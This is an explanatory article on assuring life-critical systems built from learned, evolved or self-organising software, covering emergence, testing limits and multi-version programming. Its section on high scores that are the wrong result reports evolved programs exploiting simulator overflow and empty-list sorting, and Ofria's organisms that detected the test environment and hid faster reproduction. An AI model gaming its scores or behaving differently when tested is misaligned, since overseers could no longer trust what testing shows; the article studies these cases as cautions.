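# Trusting life-critical systems to evolved, learned and self-organising software

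## What life-critical and self-organising software are

Programmers write most software as explicit instructions, such as to open a valve when the pressure passes a set value. Learned software, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data. Evolved software is a program or circuit that a computer found by repeated random variation and selection against a score. A self-organising system consists of many parts that each act on local information, with no central controller, and its overall order arises from their interactions. The makers of these three kinds of software choose a training procedure, a score or a set of local rules, then have to find out what behaviour results.

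### Life-critical systems

A life-critical system is one whose failure can directly kill or seriously injure people. An insulin pump is life-critical because an overdose can put the wearer into a coma. So are the flight-control computers that move the control surfaces on an airliner's wings when the pilot moves the stick. Another example is the control system that adds chlorine to a city's drinking water, since too little lets disease through and too much is poisonous. A payroll program is not life-critical, because its failure can cause financial hardship but does not directly injure anyone.

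Safety engineers define a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as an insulin pump delivering insulin when the wearer's blood sugar is already low. The wearer may notice and eat something before being hurt. Engineers design against hazards because whether one leads to injury depends partly on luck.

Suppose the pump's makers require that it never deliver more than ten units of insulin in any hour. Verification is checking that the system meets its stated requirements, so here it means showing, by tests or by analysis of the code, that the pump stops at ten units. Validation is checking that the stated requirements are the right ones for the real use. Ten units in an hour may be harmless for a large adult and dangerous for a small child, so a pump that passes verification can still fail validation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system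 is safe enough for a stated use. For the pump, it would list the hazards, explain what controls each one, and give the test results and field records that support each explanation. The argument applies only to the stated use, so a safety case for adults at home does not cover newborns in intensive care.

In a hand-written pump program, one line adds up the insulin of the past hour and stops the motor if the total exceeds the limit of ten. An inspector can trace that line back to the requirement and forward to the test that exercises it. If doctors decide that the limit should be eight, a programmer changes one number. This is the ideal case. Large hand-written programs contain interactions that none of their programmers foresaw, so even they are only partly traceable.

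### How a network is trained

Suppose the manufacturer wants a neural network to compute the dose. A neural network is a very large formula, *f*(*x*; *w*). The input *x* contains the recent glucose readings, the meals and the insulin already in the body. The weights *w* are adjustable numbers, possibly millions. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and sends the result to the next units. The weights are random at the start, so the doses the network computes are nonsense.

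Training needs a collection of *N* past cases, each with a dose *y* that specialists judged correct. The computer runs the network on the cases and measures how far off it is, for example by the average squared error:

*L*(*w*) = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*) − *y*ᵢ)²

Calculus then gives the gradient ∇*L*, which states for every single weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. The computer shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

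*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*)

where *η* is a small step size. It repeats this thousands or millions of times, usually on small batches of cases, until the error on other cases, which the engineers kept out of training, stops falling.

If the specialists never gave more than ten units, the network will probably not give more than ten in similar cases. But no weight represents the ten-unit limit, and changing any one weight shifts the doses in many situations at once. A programmer can add a hand-written cap to the output, but the cap, rather than the network, then enforces the limit. Engineers call software opaque when people cannot explain its outputs from its internal workings, and large neural networks are the standard example.

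### How a program evolves

To evolve a program, a computer first assembles a population of candidate programs at random from inputs, constants and operations such as "add", "multiply" and "if greater than". It runs every candidate on simulated patients and scores it, for example by the number of hours per day that blood sugar stays in a safe range. It discards the low scorers and copies the high scorers with random alterations, such as changing a constant or swapping a piece between two programs. It then scores the new generation and repeats the process for hundreds of rounds.

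An engineer can print out the winning program, so in one sense it is more readable than a network. But nobody wrote any line of it to meet a requirement. A line survived because programs containing it scored well, or merely because it didn't lower the score. The score is therefore the real specification, and whatever the simulation leaves out, such as exercise or a blocked tube, had no influence on the result. Roboticists know this problem well. In *The future of complexity engineering*, Frei and Di Marzo Serugendo (2012) surveyed research in which robots' bodies and control systems evolve together, and noted a "reality gap" between simulated and physical robotic systems.

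### How a swarm gets its order

Swarm engineers write rules for individuals, and the group's behaviour emerges from their interactions. The classic demonstration is Boids, a 1987 computer animation of a flock. Each simulated bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches the speed and heading of those around it, and moves towards the middle of the local group. *99% (Biological) Inspiration* (Hinchey and Sterritt, 2006) describes how the simulated flock moves much as a real one does, although nobody scripts the path of any bird. The paper also gives the example of ant trails, in which software "ants" leave a digital scent as they search for a short route. The scent is thinner on a long route because it is spread over more distance, so ants that follow the strongest scent settle on short routes without any ant comparing whole routes.

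Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that is not written into any of its parts. The traceability problem can therefore remain even when the code inside each member of a swarm is short, hand-written and perfectly traceable. An inspector can find the line that tells each member to "keep two metres from the nearest neighbour", but there is no line that says the group must never block the ambulance entrance.

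Checking every combination is also impractical, except for tiny groups. In *Verification of Emergent Behaviors in Swarm-based Systems*, Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues modelled the leader craft of a planned NASA swarm as having three states and fourteen possible actions. A group of *n* leaders therefore has 3ⁿ combinations of states and 14ⁿ combinations of actions. Ten leaders have about 290 billion possible joint actions at each time step, and the planned swarm had around a thousand craft of various types.

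### Frozen and adaptive software

Once the pump's network is trained, the manufacturer can fix the weights so that the network computes the same function throughout its service. The network is then frozen software, meaning learned or evolved software that no longer changes once it is in use. Alternatively, the manufacturer can let training continue in the field, so that each pump keeps adjusting its weights to its wearer. This makes it adaptive software, meaning software that keeps changing its own behaviour while in use.

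A frozen pump still gives different doses at breakfast and at midnight because its inputs differ, but the rule that turns inputs into a dose stays fixed. In an adaptive pump that rule changes too, which makes test results much less informative. If a laboratory runs a frozen network on 100,000 recorded cases, it tests the same network that patients will carry, though the recorded cases may not resemble the patients' lives. The same test of an adaptive network describes only the network as it was that day. Six weeks later every wearer has a slightly different one, and nobody has tested any of them. Engineers could try to test the process of change itself, but that is harder. However, a frozen network does not keep up as bodies, sensors and habits change.

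The distinction does not depend on how the software was made. Evolution usually ends before release, but Frei and Di Marzo Serugendo also described experiments in which it continued on board working robots. A swarm may have fixed rules and still change its formation every second. If its members also learn, testing becomes considerably harder. Rouff and colleagues pointed out that members that start out identical may meet different surroundings, learn different things and end up with different goals, so the swarm's behaviour keeps changing and is difficult to predict.

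### Biology as a model for dependable computing

Much of the case for using such software in systems that have to be reliable goes back to research programmes of the early 2000s, whose founders saw living things as machinery that keeps running without an administrator.

IBM proposed autonomic computing because increasingly complex systems needed too many human administrators. Its head of research, Paul Horn, introduced the idea in a speech at Harvard University in March 2001. In a manifesto that October, *Autonomic Computing*, IBM called complexity the main obstacle facing the industry. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code, written by more than 4,000 programmers, and some estimates of the staff needed to support a fully connected world exceeded 200 million people. IBM modelled its approach on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature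 without conscious effort. Kephart and Chess (2003) developed the analogy into a design in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. Each component has a manager program that monitors it, analyses the readings, plans a change and carries it out, and the whole system is supposed to configure, optimise, repair and protect itself.

Most of this concerned data centres and shops, but IBM described one medical scenario, in which linked systems fetch the records of an unconscious patient abroad and run simulations to find the best drug therapy. Kephart and Chess thought it virtually impossible to build test systems that capture the size and complexity of real systems, and suggested trying out new components in place, alongside older, trusted ones.

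In Germany, the complaint was that engineers decide in advance how a system should react, but cannot anticipate everything it will meet in a changing world. The name "organic computing" came out of a 2002 workshop of the German computer science society, and the country's main research funder, the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, then paid for a programme that ran from 2005 to 2011. According to its spokesperson, Schmeck (2008), the programme had 18 projects and about two million euros a year. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, gave the field's motto as "Move design-time decisions into runtime!", which is a call for adaptive software. They said that an organic system should return faster to an acceptable level of performance after a disturbance, though they did not promise better performance, and that people should still be able to step in. They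 admitted that the resulting aim, "controlled self-organisation", is somewhat contradictory. The funder also saw this difficulty, and in *SPP 1183*, its description of the programme, it asked for methods to detect and prevent undesirable emergent effects. The projects included road traffic control and formal safety analysis.

NASA's concept mission ANTS (Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm) would send 1,000 spacecraft of about a kilogram each into the asteroid belt, too far away for controllers on Earth to steer them one by one. Hinchey and Sterritt explained that the large number of craft also provides redundancy. The planners expected to lose many to collisions, and a worker craft with a broken instrument could take over the job of relaying messages. ANTS was only partly self-organising, because some craft were to be "rulers" that direct the others. Hinchey and Sterritt also worried about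 emergent behaviour going wrong. In *Biologically-Inspired Concepts for Self-Management of Complexity*, they proposed a safeguard borrowed from living cells, in which software components would destroy themselves unless they kept receiving a signal to stay alive.

These programmes were designed to deal with overworked administrators, unforeseen conditions and distant asteroids. Those are real problems, but a mission that can tolerate losing many small spacecraft is held to a very different standard from a pump or an airliner.

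### What is in use in 2026

Learned software is the only one of these kinds with a substantial place in life-critical use. Waymo's driverless taxis are the clearest example. They carry paying passengers through several American cities, using neural networks to pick out pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. American regulators have also authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use learned software, many of them for reading scans. Makers in both fields usually freeze a network before they release it, so that it doesn't keep learning while in use.

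Some evolved programs are in commercial use, but for tasks where errors don't injure people. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best. Google has used one of the resulting programs to assign jobs to machines in its data centres, where a bad assignment wastes computing power.

Spacecraft swarms are barely out of the laboratory. NASA launched Starling, a swarm of four satellites each about the size of two stacked cereal boxes, in July 2023. According to NASA's *What is Starling*, revised in March 2026, the satellites have flown in formation, shared data by radio and planned a manoeuvre by themselves in a simulated near-collision with a company's satellite. In one experiment they had to choose which GPS signals to use to study the upper atmosphere. "We did not tell the spacecraft how to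 do their science," the project manager, Caleb Adams, told NASA, and his team did not work out what the satellites had done until the experiment was over. The satellites first exchanged information to keep a common picture, so they relied less on purely local information than a bird in a flock does. NASA has simulated swarms of up to 60 craft, but in August 2026 its programme manager was still calling Starling a demonstration mission (quoted in SmallSat News, 2026), and no one's life depends on it.

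## What "hard to predict" means, and the argument against deployment

Safety engineers on a University of York mailing list were already arguing about such software in the autumn of 2000, during a discussion of computer-controlled cars. One member, Ken Frith, asked how anyone could give satisfactory assurance for a system that changes itself as it learns. Harper's *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* reports the group's advice for engineers whose customers wanted artificial intelligence in a life-critical product. They should first try to redesign the product without AI. If the customer refused, they should isolate the AI behind conventional components or, if that was impossible, withdraw from the project.

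The case for refusing can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Operators may use a life-critical system only with justified confidence that its dangerous failures are rarer than a set limit.
2. Such confidence comes either from testing and experience or from reasoning about the design.
3. Testing and experience cannot show that failures are as rare as the limit demands.
4. Reasoning about the design requires people to predict the system's behaviour from it, and they cannot do this for learned, evolved or self-organising software.
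5. So operators may not use such software in life-critical systems.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who wants to use the software has to reject a premise or change the system so that one no longer applies. Later sections test premises 1 to 3 and the proposed ways to avoid the conclusion, including isolation.

Premise 4 is ambiguous, because "predict the behaviour" can mean two things. Full prediction would mean knowing what the system will do at every moment for every input. Safety needs much less. If *H* is the set of hazardous states, an engineer has to show that

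P(the system enters *H* during an hour of use) < limit

under the approved operating conditions. Someone can know that an insulin pump will never deliver more than ten units in an hour without knowing what dose it will give tomorrow at 9:14. Software can be hard to predict in several senses, and they matter to safety only if they stand in the way of this smaller claim.

### Randomness and sensitivity

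A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody can predict where any one of them will be a second from now. The pressure is still easy to predict, because it averages over all of them. Chance fluctuations in an average of *N* independent contributions shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*, so for the litre of air they are several parts in a trillion.

The important word is "independent". If *n* parts each vary with variance *σ*², and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is

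*σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*

For a million independent parts, the average typically fluctuates by a thousandth of *σ*. A correlation of only 0.01 between the parts raises this to a tenth of *σ*, and adding more parts hardly helps. Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, described correlated behaviour after the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, a British fuel depot. Fuel shortages at Heathrow airport led many drivers to conclude that petrol was running out, and they went to fill up at once. Members of a swarm respond to one another by design, so an engineer can't assume that their errors will average out as the motions of molecules do.

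A frozen neural network usually has no randomness at all, so whatever makes it hard to predict, it isn't chance.

Even very simple systems can be sensitive to small differences. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). A small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step on average, so an error of one part in 10¹⁵ makes the forecast useless after about fifty steps. But 4*x*(1 − *x*) is never negative for *x* in this range, and its maximum, at *x* = ½, is 1, so the number always stays between 0 and 1. If the hazard were a value above 1, an engineer could prove the system safe in one line, despite being unable to forecast its value beyond about fifty steps.

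Stepney, Polack and Turner noted in *Engineering Emergence* that the path an ordinary running program takes is also very fragile to small perturbations. One mistyped character can change what a program does. This sensitivity becomes a safety problem when a small change in the input moves the system into a hazardous state. If a pump gives two units for one set of readings and eight for an almost identical set, a successful test on the first set is poor evidence about the second.

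### Behaviour that only a run reveals

Some systems follow simple rules and contain no randomness, yet seem impossible to predict without working through each step. Bedau (1997) defined this idea in *Weak Emergence*. He considered a system *S* made of small parts, with a rule *D* that determines how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of *S* is weakly emergent if it can be derived from *D*, the starting state and any later outside influences, but only by simulation, which means applying *D* repeatedly and looking at the result.

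His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A live cell stays alive if two or three neighbours were alive, and otherwise dies. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off "gliders", which are small patterns that travel across the grid. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

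Bedau meant this as a fact about the system, not about human ignorance. He argued that even a being with perfect knowledge and enormous speed would have to go through the steps. He conceded that he knew of no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, and *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by the philosopher Wilson that Bedau's definition can only describe the limits of our knowledge. A safety engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the engineer has to run the system whether no shortcut exists or nobody has found one.

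Premise 4 also doesn't follow from the undecidability of the Game of Life. Patterns in the game can be arranged to carry out any computation, so no algorithm can determine, for every possible starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. This rules out a method that works for all patterns, but many individual patterns are easy to predict. A 2 × 2 block never changes, and it takes no simulation to see that a thin scatter of such blocks will never produce a glider. An engineer can choose one of these easy patterns and doesn't have to certify arbitrary ones. The same kind of theorem applies to hand-written programs, which are already used in aircraft.

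Stepney and colleagues criticised authors who conclude that emergent behaviour is impossible to design. They argued that computer memory is itself an emergent property of logic gates connected in loops, since no single gate stores anything. They also rejected surprise as a test of emergence, because a glider would then be emergent only for people who had never seen one. In *An Initial Framework Assessing the Safety of Complex Systems* (2021), McDermid, Garnett and colleagues held that people cannot predict how complex engineered systems behave from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. On Bedau's account, by contrast, people can predict the behaviour by running a simulation with the right external conditions. In an open system, though, those conditions include every later disturbance from outside, which nobody knows in advance.

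Weak emergence also allows statistical laws. Bedau observed that most random starting patterns soon produce a glider, and that anyone can measure the proportion by running many of them. Such laws are useful, but finding them takes testing. For this kind of unpredictability, the argument against deployment therefore depends on premise 3, because if enough runs could cover the conditions of use, the lack of a shortcut would be only an inconvenience.

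### Opacity and unfamiliar surroundings

A system can be completely deterministic and still opaque. A patient person with a calculator could work out the output of a small trained network by hand and get the right answer every time, but they would still not know why the network chose a dose of six units instead of four.

An opaque program isn't necessarily unsafe, and people can sometimes verify one before they understand it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes an evolved program for a multiplexer, a component that selects one of several input signals and passes it on. The program appeared to have too few rules to do the job, so Babak Hodjat's team suspected a fault in the scoring. They tested the program on every possible case, and it was right every time. They discovered only afterwards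 that it exploited the order in which the computer evaluated the rules.

This worked because a multiplexer has few possible inputs. One with three address lines and eight data lines has 2¹¹ = 2,048. A pump that considers twenty glucose readings, each with a hundred possible values, has 10⁴⁰, so nobody can check them all. Mathematical proofs about networks can sometimes cover a whole range of inputs at once, and they too do not require anyone to understand the weights.

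Unfamiliar surroundings are a problem for all software, even the most readable. Carhart and colleagues distinguished an unexpected event, which people knew was possible but whose probability they underestimated, from an unanticipated one, which nobody had recognised as possible. They described a 2019 disruption at two London railway stations, Victoria and London Bridge, in which backup systems did not engage even though every component followed its own rules. The signals from the wider system were not strong enough to trigger the backups.

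An inspector can at least list the inputs that each rule in a hand-written pump program uses and ask what happens if one of them goes wrong. Nobody can make that list with confidence for an opaque program. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune encountered this problem when they evolved small neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Lehman and colleagues report that some of the best networks ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score perfectly by reversing its last response. The problem disappeared once they shuffled the order. If they had kept alternating, the networks would have appeared to recognise poison in every test.

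Opacity therefore does the most damage when people can't see what the software depends on and its surroundings then change. Hardware can have the same problem.

### Thompson's circuit

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of logic cells that software can reconfigure and reconnect. He used a corner of 10 × 10 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at five volts for one and zero for the other. It had no clock for timing the tones, and its cells react in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

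A computer began with fifty random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip and played it ten half-second bursts in random order, five of each tone. It then calculated

score = (1/10) |*k*₁ Σ *i*(1 kHz) − *k*₂ Σ *i*(10 kHz)|

where each *i* is the output voltage added up over one burst. Thompson chose the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ so that a circuit that merely passed its input through would score zero. The best string survived unchanged, and the rest of the next generation came from parents chosen with a preference for high scores, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string. At the start the best circuit produced a constant five volts whatever it heard. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly between the two voltages without any visible delay.

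Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed. He traced every path that could lead to the output, and about half of the circuit wasn't on any of them. Next he held the outputs of individual cells constant and kept each change that didn't degrade performance. He found that the circuit used only 32 cells. But some of these had no connected path to the output. The output of one wasn't connected to anything, yet holding it constant severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected an influence through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells.

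This is strong evidence for premise 4. An inspector working from the wiring diagram would have judged those cells irrelevant, but removing them would have broken the circuit. The diagram was accurate but left out physics that the circuit's behaviour depended on.

The circuit's performance also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. It worked perfectly throughout the temperature range in which it had evolved, about 31 °C give or take five degrees. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. In each case, the output for one of the two tones flickered for a small fraction of the time. When he loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip, the circuit that had been best scored about 7 per cent lower. Another member of the population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and a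 hundred more generations restored perfect performance.

Lehman and colleagues later wrote that the circuit worked only at the specific temperatures in the laboratory and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip. The temperature claim is somewhat stronger than the measurements support, since performance declined gradually outside a ten-degree range. Thompson did expect trouble on another, nominally identical chip, but the test he reported in 1996 used another region of the same chip.

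He also explained why conventional circuits are easier to reason about. Designers split a circuit into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how those parts may interact, and repeat this at higher levels. A clock, for example, keeps the messy voltages between ticks from affecting what the circuit computes. These restrictions leave some of the silicon's capabilities unused, but designers accept them because they make prediction possible. Thompson had removed the restrictions to see what evolution would do without them. His result is therefore evidence against unrestricted evolution on physical hardware, but much weaker evidence against an evolved program that runs on an ordinary clocked processor, where the hardware designers have already suppressed such physical effects.

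As a remedy, Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and run at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring each candidate on all of them. This might have produced a robust circuit, but he did not claim it certainly would, because no set of chips covers every combination of conditions.

### When a high score is the wrong result

In other cases the finished program is easy to explain and the mistake is in how it was scored. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the cables that bring aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The program had to stop the aircraft without putting too much stress on the machinery or the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Lehman and colleagues explain that the programs applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the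 value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress and gave a perfect score to software that would have been catastrophic on a real carrier.

In a similar case, researchers used evolution to repair a sorting program and scored each version by whether its output was in order. The winning version always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order.

Both programs passed verification against the score and failed validation, and a competent reader of the code would have caught either one. The most worrying case for a safety engineer is one in which the test itself became part of the selection. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them evolving faster reproduction. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system moved the mutant to an isolated test environment, measured how fast it copied itself, and deleted it if it was faster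 than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, so the programs that stopped copying when they received those inputs survived.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. That helped, but some programs performed the tasks that raised their speed only part of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then reproduce faster outside it. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each family line in the normal environment.

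This happened without any intention to deceive, because the test deleted every fast program that revealed its speed and left only the fast programs that didn't. Engineers building a life-critical product therefore need a final test that has played no part in selection. If they send every failed candidate back for more evolution and then repeat the same test, they are selecting for whatever passes it.

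These stories don't show how often evolution goes wrong. The editors used the field's mailing lists to ask for surprising cases, then chose from 90 submissions. In most cases the researchers noticed the fault and corrected it, and cases that nobody noticed could not be in the collection.

Newer systems still have this problem. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to pure mathematics, warns that the system optimises whatever the scoring program measures, so what a result means depends on the test cases, the penalties and even the stopping rule. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who worked with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints they needed to steer it towards valid solutions.

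### Evolved products that people can check

AlphaEvolve has also produced some of the best evidence against premise 4. People can reason about a product without being able to predict the process that made it. One of AlphaEvolve's results is an arrangement of 593 spheres in eleven-dimensional space, all touching a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The arrangement was hard to find, but a computer can check it just by confirming that each sphere touches the central one and that none of the 175,528 pairs overlap. The check doesn't require knowing how the search found the arrangement or why a language model suggested a particular change.

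The same holds for a circuit in one of Google's chips. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), engineers had to verify that a circuit altered in this way still computed the right function, and Google then included the change in the design of a forthcoming chip. A multiplication circuit has an exact specification, so the engineers could check the altered circuit against it.

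Checking succeeded less fully with the scheduling rule in Google's data centres. The rule reduces what VentureBeat calls "stranded resources", such as a machine that has run out of memory while its processors stand idle. VentureBeat also reported that Google evaluated the rule in a simulator built from past workloads. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for more than a year and, by Google's own figures, was recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Engineers can read and debug the code, which makes a hidden dependence easier to find, but Google still judged the rule by its performance in the simulator, and future workloads may differ from past ones.

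Later work has kept to tasks with a computable score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied the system to code that computes on encrypted data, and only high-ranking programs that the evaluator judged correct could become parents of new ones. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026. In *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026) again stressed that AlphaEvolve returns human-readable code.

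Measurement can do the same for hardware. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, the Space Technology 5 mission, with antennas whose shape a computer had evolved. The antennas looked like bent paper clips, and an engineer would have been unlikely to design one by hand. Engineers can still put such an antenna in a test chamber, measure how strongly it radiates in each direction and compare the results with what the mission needs. An antenna has no memory and does not learn, and its performance depends mainly on its shape, so measurements of one are good evidence about an accurate copy. Tests of Thompson's circuit did not give the same assurance about a copy, because nobody knew which properties of the chip the copy would have to reproduce.

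Some medical software is also evolved, although this is rare. At the University of York, Stephen Smith, Michael Lones and colleagues evolved classifiers that help to recognise Parkinson's disease from the way a person taps finger and thumb together. Such a classifier can be a fairly short formula that a doctor could in principle read. But reading it won't show whether it is right, because a "Parkinsonian tap" has no exact definition to compare it with. Researchers have to test it against specialists' diagnoses, which are sometimes wrong.

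Harper had seen this difficulty in 2000. Formal methods use mathematics to check a program against its specification. They take the specification as given, so they cannot establish that it describes safe behaviour in the world. Nobody can write a complete specification, in terms of pixels, for a network that has to spot pedestrians. An engineer may be able to prove limited facts about the network, for instance that small changes to an image don't change its output, but not that it recognises pedestrians. Premise 4 is correct on that question, and evidence that the network recognises pedestrians has to come from testing and experience.

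## How much testing and operating experience can show

Suppose that a system fails dangerously at a constant average rate of *λ* failures per hour, and that each failure occurs independently of the others. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is

P(no failure in *T* hours) = exp(−*λT*)

A clean run doesn't prove that *λ* is zero, but it counts against high rates, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting exp(−*λT*) = 0.05 gives

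*λ* = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*

After *T* hours without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*T*. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 rises only to 4.6, so the testing time needed depends far more on how low the limit is than on the confidence level.

For the most critical equipment on airliners, the limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) points out that even at that failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

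### Two arguments from 1993

Butler and Finelli of NASA published a similar paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, in the same year as Littlewood and Strigini's. Both papers were about hand-written programs.

Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so testers with one machine would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 machines, they would wait 114 years.

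Butler and Finelli's extrapolation suggests that fixing bugs as they appear would take far too long to make a program reliable enough for flight control. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on a given input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these numbers and extended it. A flight-control program that reads its inputs ten times a second may fail on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. The line reaches that level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take some 340,000 years to appear.

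Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a real command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Engineers tend to find and remove the frequent faults early. The remaining faults rarely appear, so removing them hardly improves reliability. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

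They also asked what a long clean run says about the future. Suppose that before the test an observer considers every value of *λ* equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem turns this into a belief with density *t*₀exp(−*λt*₀), and averaging exp(−*λt*) over that belief gives the chance of another *t* hours without a failure:

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

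A test of *t*₀ hours without failure supports only even odds of another *t*₀ hours without failure. A thousand such hours give even odds of another thousand, although they support 99 per cent confidence in the next ten. Drawing a much stronger conclusion from the same test requires a stronger belief in the system beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more must essentially have believed in the million hours before the test began.

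A good development method gives only limited support for such a belief. If a method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable products in *n* attempts, and nobody knew anything about its success rate beforehand, the chance that the next product will be reliable enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give 92 per cent, assuming that the next product resembles the others and that somebody has established that all ten met the limit.

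These results are a problem for the argument against deployment as well as for its opponents. Nobody has demonstrated a rate of one failure in a billion hours for hand-written flight software before it entered service either. The aviation standard prescribes development practices and doesn't assign the software a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini considered this insufficient, since the practices have no measured connection with the required rate. Anyone who rejects learned software because testing can't reach the limit must therefore explain why hand-written software is acceptable. The natural answer is that people can also reason about the design of hand-written software, so the argument depends heavily on premise 4.

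In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their main message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but doubts about the correctness of the simulator and the checking program had become more important. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail at most once in 10⁷ demands, and designers of a proposed newer reactor wanted at most one failure in 10⁹. Contrary to a common misreading, Littlewood and Strigini had never claimed a fixed number beyond which no software can be validated, because what testers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can collect.

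### Why several versions do not solve the problem

Hardware designers often install three copies of a component and use the majority output. If engineers could do the same with three separately written programs, each program would need only modest reliability. Suppose each program runs once a second and fails on an input with probability *p*, equal to one in a million. The majority output is wrong when at least two programs fail together. If their failures are independent, the probability of this is about 3*p*² per input, or about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculated, the chance of system failure in an hour could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred.

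In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

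The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if the programs had failed independently. That difference was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes came from mathematics that the students found hard. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line.

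Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Let *q*(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program gets input *x* wrong. One program fails with probability mean(*q*), but two fail together with probability

mean(*q*²) = mean(*q*)² + variance(*q*)

Suppose half of all programmers get the same one input in 1,000 wrong, and every programmer handles the rest correctly. Then a single program fails, on average, once in 2,000 inputs. Two programs fail together once in 4,000 inputs, rather than the once in four million expected if their failures were independent.

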